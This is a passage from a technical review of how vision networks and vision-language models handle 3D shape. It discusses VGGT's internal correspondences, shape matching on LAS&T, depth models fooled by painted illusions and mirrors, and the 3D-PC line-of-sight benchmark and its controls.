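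Corresponding parts could be a purely local matter, or they could have to fit together as views of one solid. Geometry gives a precise test for this. From the second camera, the line of sight through a point in the first picture appears as a line across the second picture, and the matching point must lie on it. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the positions of the two points, each with a 1 added as a third coordinate, then

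*x*₂ᵀ *F* *x*₁ = 0.

The fundamental matrix, *F*, is a 3-by-3 table of numbers that depends only on the cameras, so every matching pair of points must satisfy the equation with the same *F*. Because *F* has seven free parameters, a handful of arbitrary matches will usually fit some *F*, but dozens will fit only if the parts keep the same 3D arrangement in both pictures.

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, tested whether VGGT represents the fundamental matrix *F*, which it was never trained to predict. They trained small probes on each layer, using real scenes and rendered ShapeNet objects. The probes' error dropped sharply around layers 12 to 14. From roughly layer 10, many attention heads linked patches that showed the same point on an object. Earlier layers matched patches that merely looked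 alike, such as two different legs of the same chair.

Bratulić and colleagues then switched off heads to find out whether VGGT uses them. Disabling four of the matching heads in one layer greatly increased the error in the camera geometry, while disabling random heads in early or late layers made little difference. This is the best evidence that VGGT relies on correspondences that fit together in 3D, which a probe alone could not show. It doesn't explain the MOCHI score, because the experiment measured camera positions and not depth confidence. Running the odd-one-out task with the same heads switched off would show whether that score also depends on them.

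VGGT also relies on what it has learned about how things usually look. When Bratulić and colleagues covered patches in one of two pictures, about half of the heads that had matched a patch before it was covered still pointed to the right place. In scenes with identical objects arranged in a circle, VGGT did better than traditional methods as long as the lighting was uneven. When the lighting was symmetric too, every method failed, including VGGT, because the pictures didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The result with uneven lighting shows that VGGT can use light to tell similar surfaces apart, which makes the worry about shading in MOCHI more serious.

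### Dense geometry from pictures that don't match

VGGT doesn't always do noticeably worse when two pictures don't belong together, although the confidence method relies on this. In *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) gave VGGT and similar networks mixtures of unrelated scenes, repeated copies of one picture, and random noise, and the networks still produced dense 3D surfaces. Painted illusions can also mislead multi-view models.

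Paul and colleagues also built consistency measures on these networks. The measures use the predicted geometry to match pixels across pictures, then compare the pixels' DINOv2 features. The basic VGGT version gave sets with one foreign picture a worse score than real sets at only four of seven set sizes. It gave pure noise a better consistency score than real scenes at all seven, partly because different patches of noise have nearly the same features.

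These failures are compatible with the MOCHI result because the measures don't use VGGT's own confidence, and the odd-one-out rule only requires the matching pair to have higher confidence than the other two pairs. But the failures show that a convincing 3D output doesn't prove that the pictures share an object, and that a fixed confidence threshold for "same object" might not work for other kinds of picture.

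### Changing the material as well as the viewpoint

MOCHI removes texture from most of its objects. The LAS&T dataset, from *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025), instead gives the same shape a different surface in each picture. A VLM is given four panels, labelled A to D, and must pick which of B, C and D shows an object with the same 3D shape as the one in A. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

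A program makes each picture by taking a 3D model from a collection covering about 1,150 categories and replacing its surface with a random material. It then rotates the model and places it in one of 500 surroundings, which also provide the light. As a check on the synthetic pictures, the researchers coated 36 real objects, including rocks and lumps of clay, with sand, spices, paint or ribbon and took 130 photographs of them in different places.

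The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The first four columns are for synthetic images, and in the photographs only the shape stays the same.

| | New orientation | New material | Both | Both, new surroundings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 100 |
| Network trained on the task | 100 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 94 |
| o4-mini | 93 | 98 | 91 | 88 | 90 |
| Grok 2 | 92 | 95 | 89 | 82 | 89 |
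| GPT-4o | 89 | 96 | 85 | 82 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 98 | 87 | 80 | 83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82 | 88 | 74 | 69 | 70 |
| DINOv2 features | 88 | 96 | 83 | 73 | 90 |
| CLIP features | 79 | 91 | 67 | 55 | 78 |

All these VLMs are several generations old, and the scores are for the best of several wordings of the question. The models did best when only the material changed. The object then keeps its orientation and outline, so matching silhouettes is enough. Turning the object lowered the models' scores more than changing its material did, and new surroundings lowered most of them further, while people's scores hardly changed.

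Random materials make texture useless, but not misleading, for a model that matches textures. A stricter control would give a wrong panel the same material as A, so that matching by texture leads to the wrong answer, as in a cue-conflict image.

LAS&T also lets a model rely on object category, because the wrong panels contain other random objects. A model can often succeed by recognising that A and C are both chairs and that B and D aren't. DINOv2 scored 73% with everything changed, which corresponds to a normalised score of about 60%, roughly twice what DINOv2-Large got in the 2026 study. The most likely reason for the gap is that MOCHI usually requires a model to tell one chair from another.

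### Shapes that are hard to describe

Eppel and colleagues suspected that VLMs match shapes by describing them in words. When asked to explain their answers, the models mentioned general qualities, such as "bulky" or "rough", or a resemblance to a house or a bird. Mistakes often happened when a model described the same shape differently after it was rotated, or gave two different shapes the same description. A model's explanation may not reflect how it chose, so the researchers tested the idea in two other ways, both with flat shapes.

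The first comparison was between silhouettes of nameable objects and irregular shapes that a program had cut out of photographs by colour or brightness. The irregular shapes have more distinctive outlines but no names. When texture, background and rotation all changed, GPT-4o matched 91% of the nameable shapes and 79% of the irregular ones, while o4-mini matched 92% and 83%. People matched all the shapes of both kinds.

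In the second experiment, a model described each panel separately, and another model chose the match from the descriptions alone. On the irregular shapes, GPT-4o scored 77% from the descriptions and 79% from the pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher from the descriptions (68%) than from the pictures (58%). Eppel and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations contain little more about a shape than their descriptions do.

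The experiment shows that the models can reach these scores from words alone, but not that they use words when they have the pictures. Gemini's higher score from descriptions suggests instead that it can extract more from each panel than it uses when it has to compare all four at once.

Eppel and colleagues were also surprised that VLMs did about as well with 3D shapes as with flat ones, or better, and suggest that the models are more familiar with realistic scenes. But most of the 3D objects have names, unlike the irregular flat shapes. The advantage largely disappears when the 3D objects are compared with flat shapes that have names. With everything but the shape changed, GPT-4o scored 91% on the named flat shapes and 82% on the 3D objects, o4-mini scored 92% and 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78% and 80%.

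The network trained on LAS&T did almost as well as people, so the pictures contain enough information to match the objects. Its training examples came from the same generator as the synthetic tests, but it also got 94% on the photographs, so a quirk of the rendering probably doesn't explain its success. It could still rely on rough proportions, which seldom match between randomly chosen objects.

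### Shading as a cue to 3D shape

When texture is missing or useless, shading is one of the main remaining clues to the form inside an object's outline. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people and networks use it. Nicholas Baker, who led the 2018 study of scrambled silhouettes, presented the work at a vision-science conference in May 2026. The researchers made 120,000 pictures of ShapeNet objects with substituted textures, seen from many directions. Some pictures included shading and the shadows an object casts on itself, while others showed only the outline filled with texture. People and several networks classified the pictures by shape and by texture.

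People were better than every network at classifying by shape, but the gap was smaller when the pictures included shading and shadows. Tests that use only outlines may therefore overstate how strongly networks favour texture.

Shading helped people mostly with unusual viewpoints, where objects are hard to identify from their outlines, while it helped networks most with typical viewpoints. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to infer the object's 3D structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern, like texture. The difference fits that account, but limits on accuracy could also produce it. People may already recognise most objects from their outlines at typical viewpoints, so shading can improve their accuracy only slightly. A network trained on few images of chairs from below may fail to recognise one from that angle with or without shading.

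## Flat surfaces painted to look three-dimensional

A chalk drawing of a pit on flat pavement can have the same shading and perspective as a real pit. Such drawings are a good test of monocular depth models, which use a single image to predict how far away the surface is at each pixel. The model has output the physical surface if its predictions form a flat plane, or the scene in the drawing if they form a pit.

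A photograph of a pit painted on pavement often contains evidence that the pit isn't real, such as paving joints that run straight through it or a passer-by standing on top of it. A model could combine that evidence with the rest of the scene's geometry, or it could simply treat anything resembling street art as flat. Both strategies give the right answer for every painted pit, so only testing the model on a real pit could distinguish them.

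### Five kinds of illusion

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, pictures on paper, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. Their test set of 617 frames from 72 real scenes covers only the first three. They photographed these scenes with a stereo camera, which has two side-by-side lenses, and measured the true depths with a laser-based depth camera fixed next to it.

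Their much larger training set comes mostly from web videos, which have no measured depths. The researchers ran a popular monocular model, Depth Anything V2, on each frame, and found its output completely wrong in the illusion areas. They replaced those areas with a plane fitted to the surrounding surface, such as the rest of the wall. This works even if nobody knows what camera took the video. If the points (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) of a wall satisfy *aX* + *bY* + *cZ* = *e*, then dividing by the depth *Z* gives

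*a*(*X*/*Z*) + *b*(*Y*/*Z*) + *c* = *e*/*Z*.

Depth Anything V2 outputs a map of inverse depth, 1/*Z*. A flat surface is also a plane in this map, because *X*/*Z* and *Y*/*Z* give a point's position in the image.

A stereo program works differently. It finds the same point in the left and right pictures and measures how far it has shifted. This shift is called the disparity, and for two parallel cameras it is

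*d* = *fB* / *Z*,

where *B* is the distance between the lenses and *f* is the focal length in pixels. On the 617 test frames, the errors in the illusion areas were:

| Program | Input | Average disparity error (pixels) | Average relative depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.81 | 14% |
| Metric3D, rescaled | One image | 5.70 | 17% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled | One image | 4.36 | 9% |
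| DUSt3R | Multi-view | 6.74 | 25% |
| VGGT | Multi-view | 6.16 | 13% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 1.62 | 4% |
| Selective-RAFT | Stereo pair | 1.58 | 3% |

"Rescaled" means the researchers used the true depths to correct each model's overall scale and offset. Without this correction, Depth Pro's error was 12.26 pixels, so most of that error came from its scale and offset rather than from the illusions.

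The measured error also depends on how the predicted depths are rescaled. *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MonoTrap, a smaller set of 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes or transparent surfaces. Depth Anything V2 had a relative error of 53% with ordinary least-squares rescaling, but 28% with a method that ignores outlying pixels, because the false holes no longer distorted the scale of the whole image. That is still far above the 5% error of RAFT-Stereo, which uses two images instead of one.

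Some of the stereo error on Yao and colleagues' test set may come from errors in the measured depths. Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Than Meets the Eye* that for one group of pictures, each showing a monitor within a larger scene, the published depths put the screen about 3 pixels of disparity too near. Measured against those depths, a network that placed the screen correctly would usually have appeared to be wrong.

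Karim and colleagues corrected this and retested twelve monocular networks on 404 of the images. They counted a network as fooled if its typical error was larger inside the illusion than outside it. On average, the networks were fooled on 33.4% of images. The rate was highest for posters (59%) and printed sheets (47%) and lowest for monitors (about 12%). The count is only a rough guide, since a network that is inaccurate everywhere may not be counted as fooled. Size made little difference. The largest network, with 952 million parameters, was fooled on 27.5% of images, and one with 25 million parameters was fooled on 28.2%.

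### Why stereo resists pictures and fails on mirrors

Suppose a stereo camera's lenses are 6.3 cm apart, its focal length is 1,000 pixels, and a wall 2 metres away has a painting of a corridor whose far end looks 5 metres away. All the paint is on the wall, so it all has a disparity of 1,000 × 0.063 / 2 = 31.5 pixels. A real corridor's far end would have a disparity of 12.6 pixels. A program that matches points correctly will therefore find a flat wall, however good the painting is, without having to recognise it as a painting.

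If a mirror replaces the painting and reflects a lamp 3 metres in front of it, the reflection appears 3 metres behind the glass and 5 metres from the camera, so its disparity is 12.6 pixels. The program has measured the path of the light correctly, but a robot that relied on this distance would drive into the mirror. Clear glass causes the same error because the program matches points on the objects behind it.

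Yao and colleagues measured this on Booster, a set of indoor scenes with many transparent and shiny objects. RAFT-Stereo's average error was 9.55 pixels in transparent areas and 3.13 elsewhere. Depth Anything V2 had a lower average error in the transparent areas, at 7.19 pixels, but more of its pixels were off by over 2 pixels (78% against 68%). Depth Pro, again rescaled with the true depths, beat RAFT-Stereo on both measures.

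Learned regularities help here because matching alone can't locate the glass, but they don't always help enough. The twelve networks that Karim and colleagues tested on 123 photographs of real mirrors put the surface behind the glass 37% of the time on average.

Painted walls and mirrors are useful controls for each other, because a program that relies only on matching fails on the mirror, and one that relies only on appearance is likely to fail on the painting. Bartolomei and colleagues' program combines stereo matches with monocular estimates for both pictures, and discards matches that lie behind a surface where the monocular estimate seems reliable. On Booster, 9.0% of its pixels were badly wrong, compared with 17.8% for RAFT-Stereo. Its error on MonoTrap was also lower, at 3.5% compared with 5.0%, so it seems to ignore the monocular estimates when they are wrong.

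### False curvature and changes between views

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, tested monocular models on a wider range of artwork. Their benchmark, 3D-Mirage, has 468 real photographs of pavement drawings, murals and large advertisements, about 80% of them outdoors. Annotators outlined each flat or gently curved area that carries an illusion and excluded any real objects on it. The researchers then made four random crops of each photograph, with the illusion filling at least 40% of each crop, giving 1,872 pairs of a full image and a crop.

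Nguyen and colleagues gave each model two scores without measurements of the true depths. Lower is better for both. The Deviation Composite Score measures false curvature inside the outlined area, and the Confusion Composite Score measures how much that curvature changes when the surroundings are removed.

Both start from second differences. For three neighbouring values in a predicted depth map, the second difference is

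*z*(*x* − 1) − 2*z*(*x*) + *z*(*x* + 1).

The second difference of the values 2, 3, 4 is 0 because they lie on a straight line. For 2, 4, 3, it is −3. The program first rescales the values in the outlined area to a standard range, then computes the size of the second differences at every pixel.

For the deviation score, it adds up the largest tenth of these sizes, once for the full view and once for the crop. This gives each pair *i* two numbers, *t*ᵢ = (full, crop). With *N* pairs and an average of *t̄*,

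deviation = ‖*t̄*‖ + (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖*t*ᵢ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the pair treated as an arrow. If every pair were (300, 400), both lengths would be 500 and the score would be 1,000.

For the confusion score, the program drops the smallest tenth of the sizes and averages the rest, which gives *m*(full) and *m*(crop). The difference for pair *i* is *δ*ᵢ = (*m*(full) − *m*(crop)) / √2, and

confusion = |*δ̄*| + (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*δ*ᵢ|.

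If the full view is rougher in some pairs and the crop is rougher in others, the differences partly cancel in the first term but not in the second.

These scores miss some large errors. A model that predicts a flat ramp for a flat road has a deviation score of zero, because a ramp has no curvature. The rescaling also removes the size of the false relief, so on a wall facing the camera, a bump of one centimetre can score as much as a bump of one metre. A model that predicts a pit for the full view and an equally curved mound for the crop gets a perfect confusion score.

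### Results and the edited-image control

| Model | Deviation | Confusion (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, large | 495 | 6.0 |
| ZoeDepth | 589 | 15.1 |
| Depth Pro | 649 | 16.0 |
| MiDaS | 670 | 9.2 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 995 | 14.7 |
| Depth Anything V2, large, outdoor version | 1,085 | 39.2 |
| Marigold | 1,427 | 47.0 |
| DepthFM | 2,083 | 101.3 |

To measure these scores without an illusion, Nguyen and colleagues used an image generator to replace the artwork in four of the scenes with ordinary surface. The edited pictures had a deviation score of about 54, which rose to at most 65 with added noise. The originals scored about 861. The confusion score was 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the edited pictures and 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the originals.

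A sixteenfold gap is far too large to come from cropping or noise, but the control is small, with four scenes and 16 crops. The editing also removed the artwork's bold, high-contrast pattern as well as the illusion, leaving a plausible plain texture, so the gap could partly reflect a response to any busy pattern. Flat patterns with equally strong contrast but no suggestion of depth, such as an abstract mosaic, would test this.

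The ranking of the models is harder to trust than the gap. The first Depth Anything scores half as much as its successor, largely because the newer model gives its false structures crisper edges, according to Nguyen and colleagues. They also found that the large outdoor version of Depth Anything V2 scores better than the smaller ones partly because it fills difficult areas with smooth patches that match neither the road nor the picture. Models that output distances in metres may be at a further disadvantage, because a flat road that slopes away is a plane only in a map of inverse depth.

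### Training a model to flatten the artwork

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix Depth Anything V2. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy by adjusting about 4 million added parameters, roughly 1% of the model's size. They trained on 421 of the scenes and held out 47 for testing.

Inside the artwork, the training penalty is

average curvature + 0.4 × average distance from the fitted planes.

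The program fits these planes to the teacher's output in a thin ring around the artwork, and a small network sets the weight of each plane. Outside the artwork, a second penalty keeps the new model's output close to the teacher's. One in five training samples is a street photograph with no illusion, to make the model less likely to flatten everything.

The deviation score fell from 995 to 59, about the level of the edited pictures, and the confusion score fell by 87%. That was to be expected, because the training directly penalises curvature and the score measures curvature. The more useful evidence comes from the test set of Yao and colleagues, which has measured depths and wasn't part of the training. The model's disparity error there fell from 5.81 to 1.75 pixels. A comparison with simpler kinds of training shows why this second test is necessary:

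| Training | Deviation score | Error on measured illusions (pixels) | Correct order of two points in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59 | 1.75 | 96.1% |
| Pull towards a plane fitted to the ring | 60 | 2.06 | 93.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the decoder | 70 | 4.43 | 87.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder | 28 | 7.63 | 58.5% |

The last column comes from DA-2K, a benchmark in which models pick the closer of two points, so guessing gives 50%. The model with the best deviation score is barely better than guessing on DA-2K, and it is worse than the original model on the measured illusions.

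The full method lowers accuracy much less. On DA-2K, it scored one point below a version trained only to imitate the teacher, which scored 97.1%. The two were almost equal on standard indoor and driving benchmarks.

The repaired model's 1.75 pixels nearly matches RAFT-Stereo's 1.62. The repaired model has only one image and can't measure disparity, so it must be relying on something it has learned about how such surfaces look. It may have learned to use real evidence better, such as the way a wall continues around a poster, or it may have learned a rule that pictures and street art are flat and continue the surface around them. The penalty teaches almost exactly this rule, which is right for every outlined area in 3D-Mirage and for the posters, paintings and screens in the other set.

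The ordinary benchmarks rule out the crudest version of the rule, which would treat everything as flat, but they don't contain real relief that looks like street art. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, which would be the obvious controls. The best test set would pair a photograph of a real hole with a photograph of a convincing painting of it, and each photograph would include visible evidence of which one it shows.

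The cutouts around real objects are the closest thing to a control in the existing data, since the repaired model should flatten a drawing but not a person standing on it. It does this in the examples that Nguyen and colleagues show, but they don't report a separate score for it. The model still gives depth to a painted cube that seems to stick out of the ground, probably because the training pictures contain few illusions of that kind. If it had learned to use paving joints and borders in general, its results should depend less on the kind of object in the painting.

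### When one picture can't settle the question

People make these mistakes too, and street artists rely on them. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) explains that the brain infers depth from perspective, shading, overlap and relative size, which usually works but sometimes leads to systematic errors. Yao and colleagues discarded web frames whose illusions people couldn't perceive. None of the studies reports human error rates on its pictures, so the results can't show that models do worse than a person looking at the same photograph with one eye.

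Karim and colleagues point out that a corridor behind a doorway, its reflection in a mirror and its picture on a screen can all produce the same image, in which case no observer could tell them apart from that image alone. They built simulated scenes in which the three versions matched to within a trillionth of a pixel, and a classifier given only the first view stayed at chance, 33%. When their program could choose one small camera movement, it answered correctly for 61% of the scenes and gave no answer for the rest. Moving the camera distinguishes a real corridor from an ordinary screen, but a flat mirror produces the same shifts as an opening, so the program needs another clue, such as a reflection of the camera rig.

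The method is less reliable with real photographs. One camera movement reduced the typical error of the twelve networks from 4.35% to 2.98%. But where the flat and solid interpretations clearly differed, the program chose the right one only 64% of the time.

The same ambiguity affects the crops in 3D-Mirage. A tight crop of a painted pit may leave out the border, the kerb and the passers-by, and a pit is then a reasonable interpretation of what remains. The model's output may even match the geometry of the depicted pit quite well. A depth map stores only one distance per pixel, so it can't represent both the pit and the flat pavement it is painted on.

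An error on the full photograph is more serious if the photograph shows evidence that the pit isn't real. The models use some of that evidence, since false curvature was generally stronger in the crops than in the full photographs. For Depth Anything V2, not every pair changed in the same direction, because the two terms of the confusion score would then be equal, and they are 6.8 and 7.8 (× 10⁻⁴). The deviation score combines the full photograph and the crop, so it doesn't show how much of a model's error is excusable.

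Missing information is a less convincing explanation for the errors of the multi-view networks, DUSt3R and VGGT, because their errors were about as large as those of single-image models on the pictures where stereo matching located the surface well. Some of the error may come from scale, since both networks predict distances only in relative units. Yao and colleagues attribute the errors to a strong bias towards single-image cues. Bratulić and colleagues likewise warn that learned expectations can lead such networks to produce false geometry. VGGT's human-level score at matching objects came mostly from blank surfaces, where no painted scene conflicted with the evidence from the second view.

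## Networks trained to pass a line-of-sight test

Nobody tested Nguyen and colleagues' repaired depth model on a real pothole, but *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of control for a different task. The researchers trained hundreds of image networks to judge whether one object in a scene had a clear line of sight to another, and a few became as accurate as people. When the researchers then moved the objects in a new way, people did as well as before, but the best network answered only 66% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

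Visual perspective taking is the ability to work out what someone else sees. Psychologists divide it into two levels. Level 1 is knowing whether another person can see an object. Level 2 is knowing how the object looks to them, for example that a 6 on the floor looks like a 9 to someone standing opposite. The 3D-PC tests Level 1, which children master earlier.

### A green camera, a red ball and two questions

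Linsley and colleagues started with videos of everyday objects, such as a suitcase. They turned each video into a 3D scene with Gaussian splatting, a method that represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. They then loaded the scenes into a game engine and added a green camera and a red ball. The engine stores the exact position of both, so it can compute the right answers.

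Each scene had ten arrangements of camera and ball, five with a clear line of sight between them and five without. The researchers rendered images along a smooth path through the scene and threw out those in which the camera or the ball was hidden from the viewer. This left 7,480 training images from 20 scenes and 94 test images from ten other scenes.

They asked two questions about these images: which of the two objects is nearer to the viewer, and can the green camera see the red ball? Because the test images are the same for both questions, a difference in scores can't come from one set of pictures being harder to make out. (For training on the first question, they dropped images in which the two distances were nearly equal, which left 4,787.)

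The nearer-object question only requires comparing two distances. For the other question, let *c* be the position of the green camera and *b* the position of the ball. The straight line between them consists of the points

*p*(*t*) = *c* + *t*(*b* − *c*), for *t* from 0 to 1.

A camera pointing towards the ball can see it when no point on the line between them lies inside an object. A model that uses geometry therefore needs the 3D positions of the camera and the ball, and the position and shape of any object that might be in the way.

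The answer to the line-of-sight question doesn't depend on where the viewer stands, so all images of one arrangement have the same answer. There are ten arrangements in each of 20 scenes, so the 7,480 training images contain only about 200 separate examples of line of sight. With so few examples, a network is more likely to learn a rule that happens to fit those arrangements instead of a geometric rule.

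### Scores before and after fine-tuning

People saw 20 practice images with feedback and then had three seconds for each test image. Ten people answered the nearer-object question and 20 others answered the line-of-sight question. Linsley and colleagues tested 327 models. Most were standard image networks, whose frozen features they read with linear probes. They also gave three then-current vision-language models the same 20 labelled examples as the people and tested them.

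| | Which is nearer? | Can the camera see the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 74.7% | 86.8% |
| Networks with linear probes | 15 about level with humans, three better | Best network 53.8% |
| GPT-4, Gemini, Claude 3 | | 52%, 52%, 50% |
| Fine-tuned networks | 97% of them better than humans | Four reached human accuracy |

Line of sight was easier than depth for people but much harder for the networks. The VLMs still performed at chance when given a worked example and asked to reason step by step.

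Relative size may explain the networks' depth scores. If the camera and the ball have the same true sizes in every scene, the one that looks bigger than usual is nearer, and a network can learn this from the flat picture. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that relative size is a strong cue for depth, and that they couldn't tell whether people and networks used it or another cue, such as one object covering part of the other.

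A linear probe is also a poor tool for finding line-of-sight information, so the 53.8% doesn't show that the features lack the geometry. Suppose a network's features record how far left or right the camera and ball are, as a pair, and a suitcase stands in the middle. The view is clear on the left, blocked in the middle and clear again on the right. A linear classifier can put only one boundary along that scale, so it would fail even though the features contain the positions.

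With only 94 test images, the best of hundreds of scores can be well above 50% by chance. A network that guessed would typically score between about 45% and 55%, but if 327 networks had guessed independently, the luckiest would probably have scored around 65%. The actual best was far lower, so the networks weren't guessing independently, and many of the probes may have given nearly the same answer to every image. An earlier version of the study, *Walk a mile in my shoes!* (Zhou, Linsley and colleagues, 2024), used 110 test images and found a best score of 66%, about what the luckiest guesser would get. People scored 86%, almost the same as in the later study.

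The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its score on the nearer-object question changed more, from 0.26 in the 2024 version to 0.66 in the 2025 version. The 2025 correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the line-of-sight score was 0.34. Linsley and colleagues suggest that networks pick up depth cues as they learn to recognise objects, perhaps because these cues help separate an object from its background, but they caution that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

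After the researchers fine-tuned the weights of the 317 standard networks on the 3D-PC images, four networks reached human accuracy on line of sight. These four were the best of 317 on a short test, so their scores probably include some luck. A few networks also tended to make mistakes on the same images as people did. From accuracy and errors alone, one could reasonably have concluded that these networks had learned to do what people do.

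### Moving the pair past an object

To test that conclusion, Linsley and colleagues made a second set of images, called VPT-Strategy. The viewer's position stays fixed, and an object sits in the middle of the scene. The green camera and the red ball move together from one side of the picture to the other in ten small steps, with the angle between them held constant. The camera's view of the ball is clear at first, then blocked by the central object, then clear again. The set covers ten new scenes, for a total of 100 images.

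Three people took this test and averaged 87%. The best fine-tuned network, a Swin Transformer, got 66%.

Neighbouring images in such a sequence look very much alike, but the right answer changes as soon as the object gets in the way. A rule based only on the look of the camera and the ball has little to go on. Suppose that, seen from above, a suitcase extends one metre to either side of the midline and stands five to six metres from the viewer. The green camera is three metres away and points straight away from the viewer at the ball, which is nine metres away. The viewer looks down from high enough to see both. If the camera and the ball are both *s* metres to the right of the midline, the suitcase blocks the line between them when

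−1 < *s* < 1.

Now suppose that a network has learned the following rule: if the ball looks much smaller than the camera and sits higher in the picture, it is behind the object, so the answer is no. In scenes with one object in the middle, this rule would often be right. But sliding the pair sideways changes neither object's depth, so their sizes and heights in the picture stay the same, and so does the rule's answer:

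| Sideways position *s* | True line of sight | Answer by size and height |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Clear, so yes | No |
| 0 | Blocked, so no | No |
| 2 | Clear, so yes | No |

The images at −2 and 2 are the control items. If half the steps are blocked, as in the basic scenes, this rule scores 50%.

A program would do much better with another flat rule, which is to draw a line in the picture from the camera to the ball and answer no if it crosses the central object. In the example, this rule gives the right answer in all three positions without using depth. A network might therefore pass VPT-Strategy without estimating line of sight. A control for this rule would put the camera to the left of the suitcase and the ball to the right, with both nearer to the viewer than the suitcase. The line in the picture would cross the suitcase, but the real line of sight would pass in front of it.

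### What the networks were looking at

Linsley and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show which pixels most affect a network's answer. If *S*(*I*) is the network's score for its answer to image *I*, the gradient ∂*S*/∂*I* gives, for every pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Single gradients are noisy, so the method, called SmoothGrad, adds a different random noise *ε*ₖ to each of *n* copies of the image and averages the results:

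map = (1/*n*) Σₖ ∂*S*(*I* + *ε*ₖ)/∂*I*.

They compared the maps with the areas covered by the camera and the ball, using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The fine-tuned networks' maps picked out the camera and the ball, more precisely in networks that were more accurate on the basic test.

So the networks could find the objects but still gave wrong answers when the objects moved in a new way. Linsley and colleagues infer that the networks had learned a brittle strategy based on features such as the objects' size and location. In the first version of *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave the same scores and called the strategy brittle, but hadn't yet said which features it used.

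The inference is plausible, but the maps give it only weak support. They show which pixels a network is sensitive to, but not what it computes from them. A network that traced the line of sight would also have to find the camera and the ball. It would be sensitive to the object between them too, but the researchers measured overlap only with the camera and the ball. They acknowledge that they couldn't work out exactly how the networks use these features. Removing the suitcase from the images in which it blocks the view would be a more direct test. The correct answer would change to yes, but a network that ignores the suitcase would give the same answer as before.

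### Luck, unfamiliar pictures and the human comparison

The abstract of *The 3D-PC* describes the networks as having "dropped back to chance", although the best one, a Swin network, got 66%. A single network that was guessing would get 66 or more out of 100 only about once in a thousand tries, but this was the highest score of many. If all 317 fine-tuned networks took the test and guessed independently, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one reached 66%. The abstract's wording may therefore be fair to the group. Testing the Swin network on another 100 images would probably settle whether it had learned something that partly carried over.

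The drop is too large to be luck, because a network with a true accuracy of 87% would almost never score 66% or less on 100 images. Even if the four best scores on the basic test were partly luck, those networks lost a lot of accuracy when the test changed.

The different kind of picture in VPT-Strategy could explain this, even if the networks don't use a size-and-position rule. Unfamiliar objects can't be the main problem, because the basic test also used new scenes. But the arrangements in VPT-Strategy came from a different procedure, with a fixed viewpoint, a constant angle and an object in the centre. A network might have learned to compute line of sight only for arrangements like the 200 or so in its training. Similarly, the networks that Sundaram and colleagues trained on narrow bands failed to compare squares across wide ones.

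The 3D-PC could check this by also asking the nearer-object question about the VPT-Strategy images. If the fine-tuned networks still judged depth correctly, the images' appearance probably wouldn't explain their line-of-sight errors. Researchers could also fine-tune networks on sliding sequences from some scenes and test them on others, although a network might just learn the crossing rule.

The fine-tuned networks had learned either a rule about the 2D image or geometry that works only in familiar arrangements, both of which are narrower than line of sight. Which one they learned matters little for a robot that has to predict what a driver can see, but it matters a lot for deciding whether the networks use 3D shape. VPT-Strategy doesn't show which explanation is right.

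The human average is more reliable than one might expect from three people. If each person saw all 100 images, it comes from 300 answers, and it agrees with the 86.8% that 20 other people scored on the basic test. Three people are still too few to show how much individuals differ. At 87%, people got about one image in eight wrong, so the abstract overstates their accuracy by calling it "nearly perfect".

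Linsley and colleagues conclude that people estimate the line of sight. They draw on earlier experiments in which people's responses changed predictably as objects moved. Pascale Michelon and Jeffrey Zacks, for example, found in 2006 that people took longer to answer when the target was further from the observer, as if they had to trace the line. But Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say in *I'll Believe It Unless It's Too Absurd* that researchers disagree about whether people reconstruct another person's view at all or use rules of thumb about how seeing works. People's score of 87% shows that their method, whatever it is, still works after the change. The crossing rule would also have helped them on VPT-Strategy, but it should have failed more often on the varied viewpoints of the basic test, and people did equally well there.

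### Perspective taking in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated VPT-Strategy with newer models. Recent studies address related questions, mostly with VLMs, and most don't train the models before testing them.

In some of these tests, nothing blocks the figure's view. Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, photographed 144 arrangements of a toy figure and one object, and asked models whether the figure could see the object. The answer depends only on which way the figure faces. GPT-4o scored 87.5%, and the eight other models scored between 39% and 59%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored lowest, partly because 39 of its responses were objections that a toy can't really see.

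Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, showed models pictures of a room from above, with a symbol in front of or behind a person. In pilot runs, the models had trouble telling which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow. Even with the arrow, OpenAI's o3 answered only 75% to 79% of the visibility questions correctly, depending on which way the person faced, partly because some of its answers were invalid.

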